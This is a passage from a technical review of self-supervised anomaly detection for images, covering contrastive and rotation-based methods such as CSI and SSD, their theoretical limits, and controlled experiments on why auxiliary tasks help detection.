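Label smoothing alone did about as well as contrastive training alone, although it only changes the target probabilities. Adding contrastive training to a network that already used smoothing improved the score by 4.2 points with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, by 2.1 points with the normal and anomalous datasets swapped, and by almost nothing on SVHN. These gains are better estimates of the benefit of contrastive training than the gap between the top and bottom rows.

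The 14.4-point gap in the first column is also large because the Gaussian score works badly on an ordinary classifier. Winkens and colleagues list MSP at 77.1% on this pair, only 1.2 points behind their full method. The improvement over MSP is larger with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, where AUROC against CIFAR-100 rises from 86.4% to 92.9%.

Winkens and colleagues also compare their method with published results. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, it scored two points higher than the rotation-trained classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues (90.9%) and slightly lower than outlier exposure (93.3%). With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, outlier exposure scored 75.7%, which was lower than the new method. Averaged over the three dataset pairs, the new method scored 90.2% and outlier exposure 89.1%. Winkens and colleagues used a larger backbone than usual, a wide ResNet-50.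 They found that a larger network did not improve the earlier Mahalanobis detector, but could only speculate about whether it would improve the other methods.

#### Measuring how near an anomaly is

Some CIFAR-100 classes are close to those in CIFAR-10 and others are far from them, but a single AUROC does not distinguish between the two groups. Winkens and colleagues therefore devised the confusion log probability (CLP). They train five classifiers on the normal and anomalous classes together. For each anomalous test image, they average the classifiers' predicted probabilities and sum them over the normal classes. The CLP is the logarithm of the mean of these sums across the images. A value near zero means the classifiers often label the anomalies as normal.

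Leopards have a CLP of −1.93 relative to CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an average probability of about 15% for the CIFAR-10 classes. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, or about 0.5%. Calculating CLP requires labelled anomalies, so it is useful only for describing a test, not for helping the detector.

Contrastive training helped most with the nearest anomalies, raising the AUROC by 18 points for images with a CLP between −5 and 0. On leopards, the network without contrastive training did worse than guessing, perhaps because it confused them with the cats and dogs in its training data.

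Vehicles remained difficult after contrastive training. Most of the network's worst errors were pickup trucks and buses that it confused with automobiles or trucks. It scored some pickup trucks as more normal than the network without contrastive training had. These examples exaggerate the problem because they are the method's worst errors, but they show that richer features can still leave a pickup truck close to the trucks in the training set.

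### Learning features first, then fitting a detector

SSD and the method of Winkens and colleagues both learn features first, then fit a simple statistical model to them. Sohn and colleagues tested this two-stage approach in the one-class setting, with both rotation prediction and contrastive learning. They argue that the rotation head solves a different problem from anomaly detection, so its output may not be the best anomaly score.

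Their main detector is the kernel density estimate. For a test image with features z and training features z₁, …, z_M, the score is

(1/γ) · log Σₘ exp(−γ‖z − zₘ‖²),

where γ controls how quickly a training image's contribution falls off with distance. A higher score means a more normal image. The features come from the backbone rather than the projection head, and Sohn and colleagues scale them to length one.

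The CIFAR results showed that scoring by density works better than scoring with the rotation head on the same features. Sohn and colleagues also tested on Fashion-MNIST, cats and dogs, and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. In the CelebA test, faces without glasses are normal and faces with glasses are anomalies. All results are mean AUROC over five runs.

| Training | Score | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs | CelebA | Mean of five datasets |
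|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | Rotation head | 87.4% | 86.1% | 51.4% | 83.1% |
| Rotation prediction | Density | 94.6% | 86.4% | 77.4% | 86.6% |
| Rotation prediction with a projection head | Density | 95.8% | 86.4% | 69.5% | 88.2% |
| Contrastive | Density | 93.6% | 87.7% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Contrastive with rotated copies | Density | 94.5% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 89.8% |

The CelebA results are the clearest evidence against scoring by rotation errors. Glasses do not make it harder to tell which way up a face is, and the rotation head detected them no better than guessing. The same network's features gave 77.4% with the density score, so they contained information about glasses that the rotation head did not use. Contrastive features did better, and contrasting rotated copies added only one point.

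The last column is an average that includes the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results and weights each dataset by its number of classes. CIFAR-100 supplies 20 of the 43 classes and CelebA only one, so CelebA barely affects the average. Rotation prediction with a projection head beats plain contrastive learning on this average, although it loses on cats and dogs and on CelebA. So plain contrastive learning is not always the better way to learn features from a single class.

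The choice of statistical model mattered less. Sohn and colleagues replaced the density estimate with a single Gaussian, which is close to SSD's score with one cluster. With contrastive features trained on rotated copies, AUROC fell from 92.4% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.5% to 86.0% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 85.6% to 90.6% on CelebA. They conclude that these features form a compact group that one Gaussian describes well. A Gaussian also makes testing faster because the detector doesn't have to compare each image with the whole training set.

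#### Why rotated copies help a single class

Sohn and colleagues predicted that contrastive learning would spread the images of a single class too evenly over all directions. To test this, they measured how far the projection head's outputs were from a perfectly even spread. Across networks trained with different batch sizes, with and without rotated copies, the logarithm of this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with AUROC. The correlation was 0.77 when they scored the backbone features instead. Large batches made the spread more even, and with plain contrastive learning the head's outputs then detected anomalies only slightly better than guessing. Batches of 32 worked best, because very small batches kept the network from learning useful features.

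Two of Sohn and colleagues' experiments fit poorly with the idea that rotated copies help by standing in for anomalies. The first used mirror images instead of rotated copies and treated them as different from the originals. A mirrored ship still looks like an ordinary ship, so it makes a poor stand-in for an anomaly, yet mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.0% to 90.7%. Combining mirror images with quarter turns gave 93.7%.

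In the second experiment, the CIFAR-10 images were randomly rotated before training, so images at every angle counted as normal. Rotation prediction fell to 60.7% because the images no longer had a usual orientation to learn, while contrastive learning with rotated copies still reached 92.4%.

#### Less data and impure data

Sohn and colleagues also varied the number of training images and compared the results with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which scores 80.0% on one-class CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning with rotated copies matched that score with 100 images of the normal class, rotation prediction with 250, and plain contrastive learning with 1,000. They used these smaller sets only to train the features, and always fitted the detector to the full set of 5,000 images.

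In practice, the training data may contain a few anomalies. Sohn and colleagues replaced between 0.5% and 10% of the training images with anomalies, and all the methods got worse. Rotation prediction degraded slightly less at the higher levels. When they fitted the detector to as few as 50 images known to be normal, contrastive features did better, even though the features were still learned from the impure data. The anomalies can even help while the features are being learned, because contrastive learning separates them from the normal images.

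### How much of the gain needs rotation

On one-class CIFAR-10, changing only the anomaly score improves Sohn and colleagues' rotation-trained network by 2.5 points. Their plain contrastive features with a density score, and SSD with Mahalanobis distance, do about as well as the best rotation and translation detector of 2019 without using rotation. Training with rotated copies adds 3.4 points to the contrastive result, and mirror images alone add half as much, so part of the gain comes from making the network separate altered copies rather than from rotation itself.

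Sohn and colleagues essentially closed the remaining gap to CSI by averaging the scores of five networks trained with different combinations of flips and rotations. They reached 94.4% without altering the test images.

The benefit of rotation is less clear when the normal data covers many classes. On CIFAR-10, SSD matches CSI without labels, and Winkens and colleagues reach 92.9% against CIFAR-100 with labels, slightly above the 92.2% that labelled CSI reaches with four rotations. But both used larger networks than CSI, and neither group tested its method with rotated copies added. On labelled ImageNet-30, Tack and colleagues gained almost five points by adding rotations to supervised contrastive learning. Contrastive features with a distance score may therefore replace rotation on CIFAR-10, but not necessarily on larger images.

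## What a perfect rotation classifier could detect

The rotation head failed to detect the glasses in Sohn and colleagues' CelebA test. More training would not have fixed this, because even a perfect rotation classifier only compares an image with its own rotated copies and does not measure how common the image is.

### The ideal score

Let p(x) be the density of normal images, which is higher for more common kinds of image. If all four rotations are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each rotation, given a rotated image, is proportional to the density of the image you get by undoing that rotation. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities.

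At test time, undoing the correct rotation gives back the original image x, and undoing any of the others gives x in a different orientation. The ideal classifier therefore gives the correct rotation the probability

s(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + p(R₉₀(x)) + p(R₁₈₀(x)) + p(R₂₇₀(x))].

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this formula in *Self-supervised GAN*, assuming equally likely transformations and a network of unlimited capacity. Their paper is about image generators and does not discuss anomaly scores, but the consequences for detection follow by simple algebra. For example, s(x) is the same for all four copies of a test image, so averaging over them does not change it.

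The table applies the formula to a classifier whose normal data is a single class. The densities are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Test image | Density as shown, then turned by 90°, 180° and 270° | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Upright ship, ships normal | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 |
| The same ship upside down | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any image, if the normal class has no usual way up | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
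| Upright truck, a million times rarer than the ship | The ship's four densities, each divided by a million | 0.97 |

The truck scores as high as the upright ship because the factor of a million cancels. The upside-down ship scores far below the 0.25 of random guessing, although its subject is normal. If the normal class has no usual orientation, all images get the same score and the AUROC is 50%. Golan and El-Yaniv's digit experiments and Tack and colleagues' texture test come close to this case.

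Taking logarithms shows what the score leaves out:

log p(x) = log s(x) + log S(x),

where S(x) is the sum of the densities of the four orientations. The rotation score contains only s(x), while S(x) measures how common the image is in any orientation. Using the probabilities of the wrong rotations, as the Dirichlet score does, cannot recover S(x), because those probabilities are ratios of the same four densities. CSI's rotation score might recover some of it, because it uses the head's raw outputs. Adding the same number to all four outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not determine their overall level.

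Tran and colleagues demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10. Some image generators are rewarded during training if a classifier can recognise rotations of their images. Tran and colleagues trained such a classifier on all ten image classes and found that its loss was lower on horses alone than on the whole test set. A generator that produced only horses would therefore earn a higher reward than one that produced all ten classes. Their remedy adds a fifth class, for generated images, to the four rotation classes, so the classifier also compares the density of real images with that of generated ones.

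### Images outside the training data

If p is zero in all four orientations, the formula gives 0/0. Such images never occur in training, so the classifier's output for them does not affect the loss. In practice, the same is true of images with very small densities, since 5,000 photographs of ships will not include an image a million times rarer than a typical ship. Whether the detector flags a tulip then depends on how the network extrapolates.

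The ideal classifier is only guaranteed to give a low score to images that are more common in another orientation, such as the upside-down ship. Real detectors do much better. Contrastive training also made CSI's rotation head a better detector, even though it does not change the ideal answer to the rotation task. The ideal formula therefore explains some failures, but much of the detectors' success must come from how the network behaves on images it was never trained on.

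The formula is only approximate for shifts. Unlike a quarter turn, a shift can't always be undone, because it pushes part of the image out of the frame. Many different photographs can therefore produce the same shifted image, and the ideal classifier has to add up all their densities. In Golan and El-Yaniv's version, the mirrored strip at the edge also reveals nearly every shift, and a network that relied on it would recognise shifted tulips as easily as shifted ships.

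### Rotated copies as surrogate outliers

Some detectors train on surrogate outliers, which take the place of the unknown test anomalies. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what these detectors estimate. Suppose a classifier learns to separate equal numbers of normal images, with density p_in, and outliers, with density p_out. The ideal classifier gives an image the probability

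p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

of being normal. This ranks images by the ratio p_in/p_out. Estimating the density of normal images gives the same ranking as using uniform noise as the outliers, because p_out is then constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as a reason why density makes a poor anomaly score for images, since learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a network little about telling them from other photographs.

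The same analysis applies to rotation prediction. If the outliers are normal images turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, the ratio p_in/p_out equals 3s/(1 − s), where s is the ideal rotation score. This ratio rises with s, so the two detectors rank images identically. The ratio is undefined where both densities are zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole range of possible inputs, but rotated ships cover very little of that range.

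Outlier exposure mixes the density ratio with the classifier's confidence. Let a be the ideal probability that an image is normal, and m the highest class probability that an ideal classifier trained on K normal classes would give it. The MSP of the ideal network trained with outlier exposure is then

a · (m − 1/K) + 1/K.

With ten classes, an image that is probably normal but hard to classify (a = 0.8, m = 0.5) scores 0.42. An image that is less likely to be normal but easier to classify (a = 0.5, m = 0.95) scores about 0.53, so the detector ranks it as more normal.

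Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these ideas with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the training outliers. The table gives FPR95 with normal images as the positives. The test images in the OpenImages column come from the same source as the training outliers.

| Detector | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
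| Outlier discriminator, separate network | 0.0% | 6.2% | 83.8% |
| Outlier discriminator, backbone shared with a classifier | 0.0% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Class head of the shared network | 35.9% | 28.0% | 58.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |

The discriminators detect OpenImages almost perfectly but do worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. So a good estimate of the density ratio for one set of outliers can be a poor score for detecting another.

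The theory assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the ideal solution. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that networks have biases of their own. In their experiments, the separate and shared discriminators differ by six points on CIFAR-100, even though they have the same ideal output. The shared network's class head also does much better than the ordinary classifier on SVHN, although the class head's own loss uses no outliers. Ahmed and Courville saw a similar effect when a rotation head improved the class probabilities. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, however, sharing the backbone hardly changed the class head's mean FPR95 (67.2%, compared with 67.6% for the ordinary classifier).

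### Feature length and the missing term

The length of CSI's feature vectors may provide some of the information missing from the rotation probabilities. Draganov and colleagues argue that contrastive training lengthens the vectors of common inputs most. Because CSI trains on every image in all four orientations, the length should reflect how common an image is in any of them, which is what S(x) measures.

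In one simulation, Draganov and colleagues trained a small network on four artificial classes, the most common of which made up about half the data. The vectors of the more common classes grew longer. But even at best, length understates differences in frequency. When training pulls a vector towards its partner, the gradient has size sin(φ)/‖z‖, where φ is the angle between the two, so longer vectors take smaller steps. If the angle stayed constant and nothing else affected the length, the length would grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps, so an image type seen 16 times as often would end up with vectors only about twice as long.

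Other factors affect the length. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, shortens the vectors, and in one non-contrastive method they shrank even without it. Clearer images also tend to have longer vectors. About 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and their labels agreed more for images with longer vectors. A blurred photograph of an ordinary ship might therefore have a short vector too. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether any formal bound links a vector's length to how much the image differs from the training data.

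### Whether detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm trained only on normal data can guarantee good detection in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and gave fuller results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Their framework starts with a set of possible detectors, such as all the functions a given network can compute, and a set of possible situations, each with its own normal data and anomalies. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector in the set, given enough normal examples. The same number of examples must be enough for every situation.

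If normal and anomalous images can overlap without restriction, detection is not learnable. Two cases can have the same normal data but different anomalies. The best detector for one may then be wrong for the other, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases. Even without overlap, detection is not guaranteed to be learnable if the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, as is usual for neural networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into normal and anomalous in every possible way.

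Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection is learnable. In the one-class setting, with a finite number of possible inputs and no overlap between normal and anomalous data, the set of detectors must contain almost every possible function. A more practical result, for a finite number of possible normal distributions, requires that for each distribution a single detector be nearly optimal on both the normal data and every allowed kind of anomaly. Detectors that threshold the ideal rotation score fail this condition if upright trucks are among the anomalies, because any threshold that accepts the upright ship also accepts the truck. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work universally and that different situations need different algorithms.

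Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get a more positive result by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can depend on the situation. Detection is then learnable if every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from all normal images. The detector can accept everything within τ of a training image. This rule never accepts an anomaly, and it covers more of the normal images as the training set grows. If the normal images also fit within a region of limited size, the same number of examples is enough for all situations. But requiring only that normal images and anomalies don't overlap, with no gap between them, is not enough even under the relaxed definition, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

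Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data has helpful properties such as this gap. The gap probably doesn't exist in pixel distance, since moving a ship a few pixels can change more pixel values than replacing it with another object. They note that a suitably trained network can separate normal images from anomalies in its features, but their theorems do not show which training tasks produce such features.

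### The "wrong question" objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training an ordinary classifier does not require it to separate normal images from anomalies. Methods based on class probabilities measure how uncertain the predicted class is, and distance-based methods measure how unusual an image's features are. Neither is the same as measuring whether the image comes from a different source.

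In one of their experiments, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the anomalies. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Telling cats from vehicles requires none of the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each set of anomalies, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and anomalous images, which gave it information that no real detector would have. On the harder sets, the classifier still could not fully separate the two groups. They treat its remaining error as a limit for all feature-based methods, but this is too strong, because Mahalanobis distance and density estimates can produce curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot.

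Their other main finding, which does not depend on that limit, is that keeping only the directions in feature space most useful for a given set of anomalies raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

Li and colleagues count CSI and SSD among the feature-based methods, but the networks in these experiments all learned from class labels. An auxiliary task can make a network keep features that classification would discard, as contrastive training did in Winkens and colleagues' example with points on a plane. Whether it keeps the right ones depends on the task. Cats and dogs usually appear the same way up, so a network can learn to predict their rotations without learning much about the difference between them. Even CSI, which adds contrastive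 training, did badly on this pair.

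## Controlled experiments on why the tasks help

A perfect rotation classifier would miss many of the anomalies that real detectors catch, so the detectors' success must come from what networks learn from the task in practice. The researchers who built these detectors offer three explanations.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rotation prediction teaches a network about shape. A network can often recognise a zebra by its stripes, and training on class labels reinforces this. But stripes don't show whether the zebra is upside down, so a network trained to predict rotation must also learn about the animal's outline.

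Tack and colleagues regard the altered images as stand-ins for anomalies. On this view, learning to distinguish upright ships from sideways ones helps a network distinguish ships from other objects, such as tulips.

Golan and El-Yaniv emphasise test time more. The network learns to recognise transformations using features of the normal class. Other objects lack some of these features, so the network makes more mistakes on them, and these mistakes indicate an anomaly.

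All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If rotation training helps because the network learns about shape, it should improve even a detector that never rotates a test image. If the altered images help by standing in for anomalies, the best alterations should be those that make a normal image look most abnormal. If the detector relies on the network failing at the task on unfamiliar objects, the network has to solve the task reliably on normal images.

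### Shape and texture

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test their argument, which they illustrated with a picture of a zebra. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether rotation prediction makes networks rely more on shape, but did not study anomaly detection. The tests used 1,200 images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the outline, counting only answers that match either the outline or the surface.

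Researchers trained networks on ImageNet using various tasks and froze the convolutional layers, which extract the features. They then trained new output layers on the class labels so that every network could classify objects.

| Network | Training task | Shape bias | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Class labels | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
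| AlexNet | Rotation prediction | 47.0% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Rotation prediction | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

Rotation prediction raised the shape bias of both networks, as expected from the zebra argument, but most of the change came from weaker use of texture. The ResNet-50's shape matches barely increased, while its texture matches fell by 18 points. Hermann and colleagues suggest that textures that look the same at every angle don't help predict rotation, so training does little to make the network learn them. The network's features are also worse for classifying objects in general, which may account for some of the fall.

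The effect seems to need the prediction task. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on class labels and rotated some of the images, without training it to predict the rotation, its shape bias barely changed (19.4%, compared with 19.5% without rotated images).

A network trained on class labels with SimCLR's crops, colour distortion and blur had a higher shape bias than the one trained on rotation prediction. Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias to 62.2% with gentler cropping, stronger alterations and longer training. If shape bias explains the gains in anomaly detection, these classifiers should also be good detectors, but Hermann and colleagues did not test them on anomalies.

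Later papers also find that self-supervision reduces texture bias only partly. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports a strong texture bias in most of the self-supervised networks it covers. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) finds that self-supervised networks are still heavily biased towards texture, though all but one of the methods it compares are less biased than a supervised network. *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning* (2019) looks at the drawback of learning less about texture. For classifying textures, features from the first two layers worked better if the network had learned to detect solarization, which inverts the brighter pixels, than if it had learned to predict rotation.

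The best evidence for the shape explanation in anomaly detection is indirect. In Ahmed and Courville's experiments, adding a rotation head improved detection even though the detector used only the class probabilities of upright images. The gain cannot come from the network failing to predict the rotation of anomalies, because the detector did not use rotation predictions. It could come from features that capture shape better, or from some other improvement in the features.

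Moon and colleagues doubt that whole-image rotation adds much to a classifier's features. They argue that the parts of an object that reveal its orientation, such as the head, are usually the ones that already reveal its class. As evidence, they present heat maps of the image regions that most influence the classifier, which cover more of the object after training with rotated patches than after training with whole-image rotation. But the maps show only a few images, and whole-image rotation still improved detection on all six of their test sets.

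The zebra argument is also harder to apply to the one-class setting, which has no class labels to encourage a network to rely on stripes. A network trained only on ships may still need to learn their shape to predict rotation, but there is no classifier that relies on texture to compare it with. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the benefit more broadly, saying that the learned features keep whatever "semantic and geometric cues" identify the transformation. This description covers both settings, but the paper presents it as a definition of the task, not as an experimental result.

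### Three experiments with handwritten digits

Golan and El-Yaniv tested their explanation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each experiment, a network trained on images of a single digit and learned to distinguish only two versions of each image. The detector then had to separate new images of that digit from images of a different digit.

| Normal digit | Anomalous digit | What the network learned to detect | AUROC |
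|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Whether the image was mirrored left to right | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Whether the image was mirrored left to right | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | Whether the image was shifted by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

An 8 looks much the same in a mirror, so a network trained on 8s can learn little from mirroring them. Using shifts instead of mirror images raised the AUROC by 27 points on the same two digits. This is good evidence that the task helps only if the network can solve it on normal images.

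The high score for 3s is less informative than it looks. The anomalous 8s look the same in a mirror, so the network could fail on them because there is no clear way to tell whether they are mirrored, rather than because it has never seen an 8. A 7 would have been a better anomaly, since it is just as unfamiliar but clearly changes when mirrored.

The shift experiment avoids this problem. A 3 moved by seven pixels is as far off-centre as an 8 moved by seven pixels, so a network that used only position would do equally well on both. The detector still separated the digits, so the network must have relied partly on features of an 8. The idea that shifted images serve as stand-in anomalies explains this result less easily, because an off-centre 8 looks nothing like a 3.

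Golan and El-Yaniv also examined which images get high scores. They trained a network on images of the digit 3 with a few geometric transformations, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels in images of a 0 to raise the average probability of the correct transformation. After 200 steps, the 0s looked like 3s. Actual 3s hardly changed under the same procedure. The score therefore seems to depend on features of the normal digit, not just on how easily an image's orientation can be recognised. They show only two examples of each digit, and digits are much simpler than photographs.

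Blurring, sharpening and gamma correction made Golan and El-Yaniv's main detector worse, perhaps because they erase useful features. Alternatively, a network may be able to detect blur from local detail without identifying the object in the picture. It would then detect blur as easily in a tulip as in a ship, and the score would not separate the two.

### Rotated copies as the same image or as different ones

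Tack and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a network should treat altered images. They added one alteration at a time to plain SimCLR, which averages 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10. For each alteration, they trained one version to pull the altered copy towards the original, as SimCLR does with crops, and another to treat the altered copy as a different image.

They also measured the "OOD-ness" of each alteration, the AUROC with which the plain SimCLR detector separates altered images from unaltered ones. A higher value means the alteration makes normal images look more abnormal.

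| Alteration | OOD-ness | AUROC, copies treated as the same image | AUROC, copies treated as different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffling pieces of the image | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Masking out a square | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Sobel filter, which keeps only edges | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

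Treating rotated copies of an image as the same image lowered the AUROC by 11.4 points, while treating them as different images raised it by 6.4. The 6.4-point gain is for the complete CSI method, including its rotation head. Contrasting the rotated copies without that head gives an AUROC of 91.6%, still 15 points higher than treating them as the same.

This result fits the stand-in explanation well, but it also fits the others. Under the stand-in explanation, the detector should get worse when training pulls normal images and stand-in anomalies together, and better when training pushes them apart. However, a network that gives a ship the same features at every angle also has to discard information about orientation, and with it some information about how ships are built. It can also no longer make mistakes about a tulip's rotation that would reveal the tulip as an anomaly. The experiment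 shows that orientation is useful for detection on CIFAR-10, but not how the detector uses it.

The OOD-ness ranking gives more specific support to the explanation that transformed copies stand in for anomalies. Rotation and shuffling make images look most abnormal, and they also help most when training treats the copies as different from the originals. The ranking predicts the benefit of the other transformations less reliably. Masking has a higher OOD-ness than blur or noise but helps less, although all three results are within a point of each other.

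If plain SimCLR features separate rotated ships from upright ones, a rotation head can probably learn to do the same. The OOD-ness ranking therefore also measures how well the network can solve the task on normal images, and Golan and El-Yaniv's explanation depends on the network solving it.

Shuffling is almost as abnormal as rotation by this measure, yet its result is 3.6 points lower. This may be because a network can detect shuffling from the seams between the pieces, without learning about the object. Quarter turns leave no such traces. If so, a good alteration must both make an image look abnormal and be recognisable only by learning about the object.

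Blur slightly improved CSI, although it had made Golan and El-Yaniv's detector worse. Their detector depends entirely on recognising the transformations. CSI also uses similarity to the training images, so it can still detect anomalies if the network recognises blur equally well in normal and anomalous images.

Experiments suggest that learning to separate altered copies from the originals can help even if the copies do not resemble anomalies. SimCLR normally turns some images grey and treats them as the same as the originals. Tack and colleagues found that removing this step lowered the AUROC from 87.9% to 78.4%, while keeping the grey copies but treating them as different images gave 88.3%, even though a grey photograph of a ship still shows an ordinary ship. Sohn and colleagues also got a gain from mirror images. Real outliers should be better stand-ins for anomalies than any altered ship,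 but they made CSI worse.

The augmentations that SimCLR uses to make different versions of the same image matter even more than the choice of stand-in. Removing random cropping lowered the AUROC to 55.7%, a larger change than any in the table.

### Detection improves while classification does not

Tack and colleagues tested whether rotated copies also help by making the features better in general. They trained plain SimCLR and CSI on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels, then used labels to train a linear classifier on each set of features. The classifier was 90.48% accurate with SimCLR's features and 90.19% with CSI's.

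CSI's features are therefore no better for telling familiar classes apart, even though CSI detects anomalies better. This is evidence against a general improvement in the features, and it fits the stand-in explanation and the failure explanation about equally well. It is weaker evidence about shape, because a linear classifier could reach the same CIFAR-10 accuracy by using texture with one set of features and shape with the other.

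### Textures without a right way up

Tack and colleagues also tested rotation on photographs of textured surfaces, where it should not work because a patch of such a surface usually looks just as ordinary after a quarter turn. The normal images came from the Describable Textures Dataset, and the anomalies were pictures of textiles.

Adding rotation as a shifting transformation made the detector worse than plain SimCLR, while adding Gaussian noise, which changes how a texture looks, made it better. Choosing between the two by OOD-ness would also have selected Gaussian noise.

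All three explanations account for the failure of rotation on textures. A texture has no overall shape to learn, a rotated texture is not a convincing anomaly, and a network cannot predict the rotation even on normal images. The success of noise is more informative because shape can hardly contribute to it. The stand-in explanation fits best, since a noisy texture does look abnormal. The failure explanation could account for the result only if the network found noise harder to recognise in pictures of textiles than in the normal textures.

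In some applications, a rotated normal image is an anomaly. *SubspaceAD* (2026) gives the example of transistors in MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured products. All the normal transistors face the same way and a misrotated one counts as a defect, so a rotated copy is an example of what the detector should find, not just a stand-in for it.

### When rotation helps

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rotation Has Two Sides*, asked why rotation works better for some CIFAR-10 classes than for others. They trained a four-way rotation classifier on each class and compared its accuracy with its one-class AUROC. The two had a correlation above 0.9, both across the ten trained classifiers and over the course of training for each class.

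The correlation during training is weak evidence, because rotation accuracy and AUROC both rise as the network learns and would correlate even if neither caused the other. The correlation across classes is more informative, but part of it may follow from the scoring method. A detector that scores images by their rotation errors gives a high anomaly score to any normal image whose rotation it gets wrong, which lowers the AUROC.

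Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to images without a clear orientation, such as an aeroplane photographed from below against the sky. They labelled these images by hand in the CIFAR-10 training set. The table compares the share of such images in each class with the one-class AUROC of two detectors that Tack and colleagues trained using the same kind of network.

| Normal class | Images without a clear orientation | Rotation prediction | CSI |
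|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.9% | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Horse | 2.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| Ship | 2.5% | 92.3% | 97.9% |
| Truck | 2.9% | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| Deer | 7.8% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Dog | 8.5% | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Frog | 14.9% | 88.9% | 95.1% |
| Aeroplane | 15.3% | 78.3% | 89.9% |
| Bird | 17.0% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Cat | 18.5% | 80.8% | 86.4% |

Both detectors tend to do worse on classes with more images that have no clear orientation, with a correlation of about −0.8 for each detector. Frogs are an exception, since CSI scores 95.1% on them although 15% of their images have no clear orientation. Other differences between classes could also matter. For example, cats are hard to separate from dogs for reasons that have little to do with rotation.

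Comparing images within each class avoids most of this problem. For the six classes with the most images lacking a clear orientation, Wang and colleagues measured CSI's AUROC separately for images with and without one. The average was 94.7% with a clear orientation and 86.4% without. The gap was largest for aeroplanes, where AUROC fell from 93.2% to 73.1%. The network often mispredicts the rotation of both anomalies and aeroplanes without a clear orientation, so its errors do not separate the two.

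#### Exempting the unclear images

Wang and colleagues then changed the training, which required finding the unclear images without hand labels. They first trained SimCLR on the normal class without rotation. They then trained a small extra layer to choose images from a pool of photographs at all four angles, so that the chosen set matched the originals as closely as possible in feature space. If the layer scores a rotated copy at least as high as the upright original, the method treats the rotation as having made no important change to the image.

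Compared with the hand labels, and averaged over the ten classes, this procedure found 89% of the unclear images, and 85% of the images it picked were correct. (The paper prints these two averages the wrong way round.)

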